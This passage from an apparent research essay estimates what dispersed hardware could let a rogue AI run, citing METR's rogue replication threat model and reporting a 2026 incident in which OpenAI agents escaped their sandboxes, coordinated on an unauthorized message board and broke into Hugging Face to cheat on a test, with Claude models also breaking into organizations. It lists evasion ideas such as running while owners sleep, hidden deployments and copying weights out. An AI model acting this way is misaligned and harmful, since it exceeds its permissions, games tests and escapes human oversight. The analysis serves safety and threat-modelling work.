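Machines joined by short cables avoid most of the delay, so a small cluster in an office can do much better than the same machines in different homes. In December 2025 the hardware reviewer Jeff Geerling connected four Mac Studios with 1.5 TB of memory in total. They ran Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, at a little under 30 tokens a second. By the speed rule, a single Mac with enough memory for the whole model could have reached about 40, so the extra machines mainly provided the memory to hold the model.

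Fifteen 512 GB Mac Studios have enough memory for a 10-trillion-parameter model, but they would run it slowly even in one room. If the machines work in sequence, they have to read 780 GB per token at 800 GB per second, which takes about a second. To go faster, all fifteen would have to work on every layer together, each reading its own fifteenth of the weights, which in theory gives 15 tokens a second. But they would have to exchange results many times for every token, and they would lose much of the gain waiting for each other.

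D(t), the largest requirement that dispersed hardware can meet, is therefore higher than the capacity of the best single machine, but it depends on how fast the model must run. At tens of tokens a second, a few workstations in one room can run a trillion-parameter model if it is sparse enough. At about one token a second, $335,000 worth of workstations could run a model as large as Nesov estimates frontier models to be.

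### Many separate copies

Independent copies of a small model need almost none of this communication. Two agents that cooperate by exchanging text send a few bytes per token, thousands of times less than the 32 kilobytes in the commenter's example. If the owner of one home computer switches it off, the group loses only one copy, whereas a large model would stop entirely if that computer held the only copy of one of its parts.

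For these reasons, an AI spread across home computers would do best with a model that fits on each computer, if such a model is capable enough.

### How many machines there are

Nobody publishes a count of the dispersed hardware that could run useful AI models, so any total is rough. Valve, which runs the game store Steam, reported 132 million monthly users in 2021. A guess based on Valve's surveys is that 2% of them have a graphics card with at least 24 GB of memory, which would be about 2.6 million cards. Most of the other users have a card that could hold a model of several billion parameters.

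Together, the 2.6 million cards would have about 62,000 TB of memory. Nvidia ships more than 1,000 racks a month with about 20 TB each, so data centers add that much memory in about three months. The cards are further behind in computing speed. At 10^14 FLOP/s each, they total 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 was equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, or about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s, nearly 60 times as much.

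Large-memory workstations such as the Mac Studio are harder to count because Apple doesn't disclose how many of each version it sells. Ten thousand Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each would add about 8% to the combined memory of the gaming cards.

Small clusters may matter more than home PCs. If 1% of the 15 million chips were in the server rooms of universities and ordinary companies, that would be 150,000 chips in nearly 19,000 eight-chip servers. Together they would have more than half the computing speed of all the large gaming cards. Each server could hold a trillion-parameter model by itself. An AI that broke into a few dozen of them would have better hardware than one that took over thousands of home PCs, although universities are more likely than gamers to monitor their machines.

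A rogue AI could get only a small part of any of these stocks. After getting into a machine, it would still have to keep the owner from noticing. At full speed, a top gaming card draws about as much power as a small heater, its fans are loud, and games on that PC run very slowly. To avoid being noticed, the AI could run only while the owner is asleep, but that would cut its computing by more than half.

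### METR's rogue population

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) considered how large a population of rogue AIs could become. It assumed the AIs had roughly human skills, already had their own weights, and could look after themselves without human help. They would earn money, for example through fraud, and spend it on more chips. METR found no decisive barrier to a population that could do the work of thousands or even millions of people.

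One of METR's examples was scams in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to get a company to send them money. METR estimated that rogue AIs would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they took over 5% of this business. The AIs could buy chips much as small companies do and, as Wijk also suggested, run them in many small clusters.

Rogue AIs with $300 million could buy about 45,000 RTX 5090s at late-2026 prices, not counting the computers needed to house them. Alternatively, they could pay for about 165 racks for a year at $1.8 million each, excluding electricity. That would be enough to run 23,000 agents that use a 10-trillion-parameter model. This budget would be large for a criminal organization, but it is less than 1% of what Anthropic spends on computing in a year.

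The size of a model also limits how many rogue copies can exist. One LessWrong user, who wrote a fictional timeline about rogue AIs, at first expected them to have larger effects, but concluded that a model of roughly human ability would be too big for more than a few million copies ever to be at large. Another user worries more about a model with 7 to 70 billion parameters, trained specifically to spread like the ILOVEYOU worm, which infected millions of computers in 2000, but hopes that a model of that size would be too bad at long tasks to survive by itself.

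METR nevertheless gave the scenario lower priority than other dangers. There is a good case for that. As Ngo argued, AIs that stay inside the company that built them may be more dangerous. Criminals with the same weights could also run the same scams without any AI going rogue. Still, the estimate suggests that shortages of money and chips alone would not limit such a population to a handful of copies.

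### Agents that use a model somewhere else

An agent can use a model that runs in someone else's data center, as long as it has an account there, which it could pay for or steal. Its own hardware then only has to run the small program that controls it, which sends text to the model, receives the next command and carries it out. A cheap rented computer or an old laptop is enough for that.

OpenAI's models showed in July 2026 how far agents can get this way. The company was testing how well they could attack software, with many of the usual safeguards off. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), to cheat on the test, the agents escaped the isolated computers that ran their commands, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*,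 report that about 1,200 agents used a message board they had set up without permission and that about 700 joined the attack.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI (2026) later added that they had also used one outside account to relay traffic and another to store data. The model that chose their commands apparently stayed on OpenAI's hardware throughout. When OpenAI stopped the test runs, any programs the agents had left elsewhere no longer had a model to direct them.

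We can be less sure that no copy of the weights left the company. OpenAI didn't say in its August account whether any did. By July 19 the agents had administrator access to a research cluster and had reached passwords and keys for cloud services. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a second internal model that found key material left behind by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator login.

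The weights probably stayed where they were. AI companies normally keep the servers that hold the weights separate from the ones that carry out an agent's commands, and they limit how much data can leave. The agents were also trying to get a better test result, and copying their own weights would not have helped with that.

But the outside investigators could not settle the matter. Jackson and Ford note that OpenAI let them examine only the period from June 26 to July 13 and gave them no access to the model behind 95% of the agents. The agents spent most of the following week moving through OpenAI's network. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the model, but that would not affect a copy stored elsewhere. If the weights took 2 TB, an agent with a one-gigabit connection could have copied them in about four and a half hours. It would then have needed roughly five workstations with 512 GB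 of memory each to run them.

If the weights stayed on OpenAI's machines, the incident partly supports the people who find data centers reassuring. OpenAI could stop the agents because it owned the machines the model ran on, but it took eight days from the first break-in at Hugging Face because nobody at the company had realized what was happening. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that Claude models had broken into three organizations, in one case as early as April, without anyone noticing at the time.

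Future agents may be harder to cut off. A LessWrong commenter pointed out after the incident that an agent could copy its controlling program to an outside computer and use stolen logins to keep running on OpenAI's servers. It could also leave dormant copies of the program that start up once the model goes on sale to the public. With an open-weight model, it could switch to another provider whenever one closed its account. Each provider could still stop it, but would first have to recognize it among many paying customers.

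An agent might also hide inside the company that runs it. In *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, Vermes quotes a METR study's prediction that unauthorized deployments will become substantially more robust within months. An investigator of the July incident wrote in late August that frontier agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden deployment inside an AI company within six months. Such agents would have frontier hardware and would not need home computers.

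### What can run without a data center

To be independent of data centers, an AI has to use a model that dispersed machines can run. The table gives the limits at 4.8 bits per parameter. Its last column divides a rough estimate of the stock of gaming cards by the number each copy needs, assuming every card is available.

| Model | Machines for one copy | Tokens per second for one text | Copies if every card took part |
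|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | One ordinary gaming card | About 60 | Around 100 million |
| 30 billion | One card with 24 or 32 GB | 55–100 | 2.6 million |
| gpt-oss-120b | One PC with 96 GB of ordinary memory | Up to 33 | Not known |
| DeepSeek R1, 671 billion | One 512 GB workstation | Up to 36 | Not known |
| 1 trillion | 20 to 25 gaming cards in different homes | About 1 | About 100,000 |
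| 10 trillion, 1.3 trillion active | 15 workstations in one room | 1 to 15 | Not known |
| 10 trillion, 1.3 trillion active | About 200 gaming cards in different homes | About 0.1 | About 10,000 |

A rogue AI that controlled 1% of the large gaming cards could run 26,000 copies of a 30-billion-parameter model, each at several times the speed of human thought. It could instead use the same cards to run about 100 copies of a 10-trillion-parameter model, each writing one token every ten seconds. For now, the only models that dispersed hardware can run quickly and in large numbers are ones that have not been shown to be capable of contributing seriously to a takeover. That would change, without anyone buying new machines, if someone fitted a dangerous model into 24 GB of memory.
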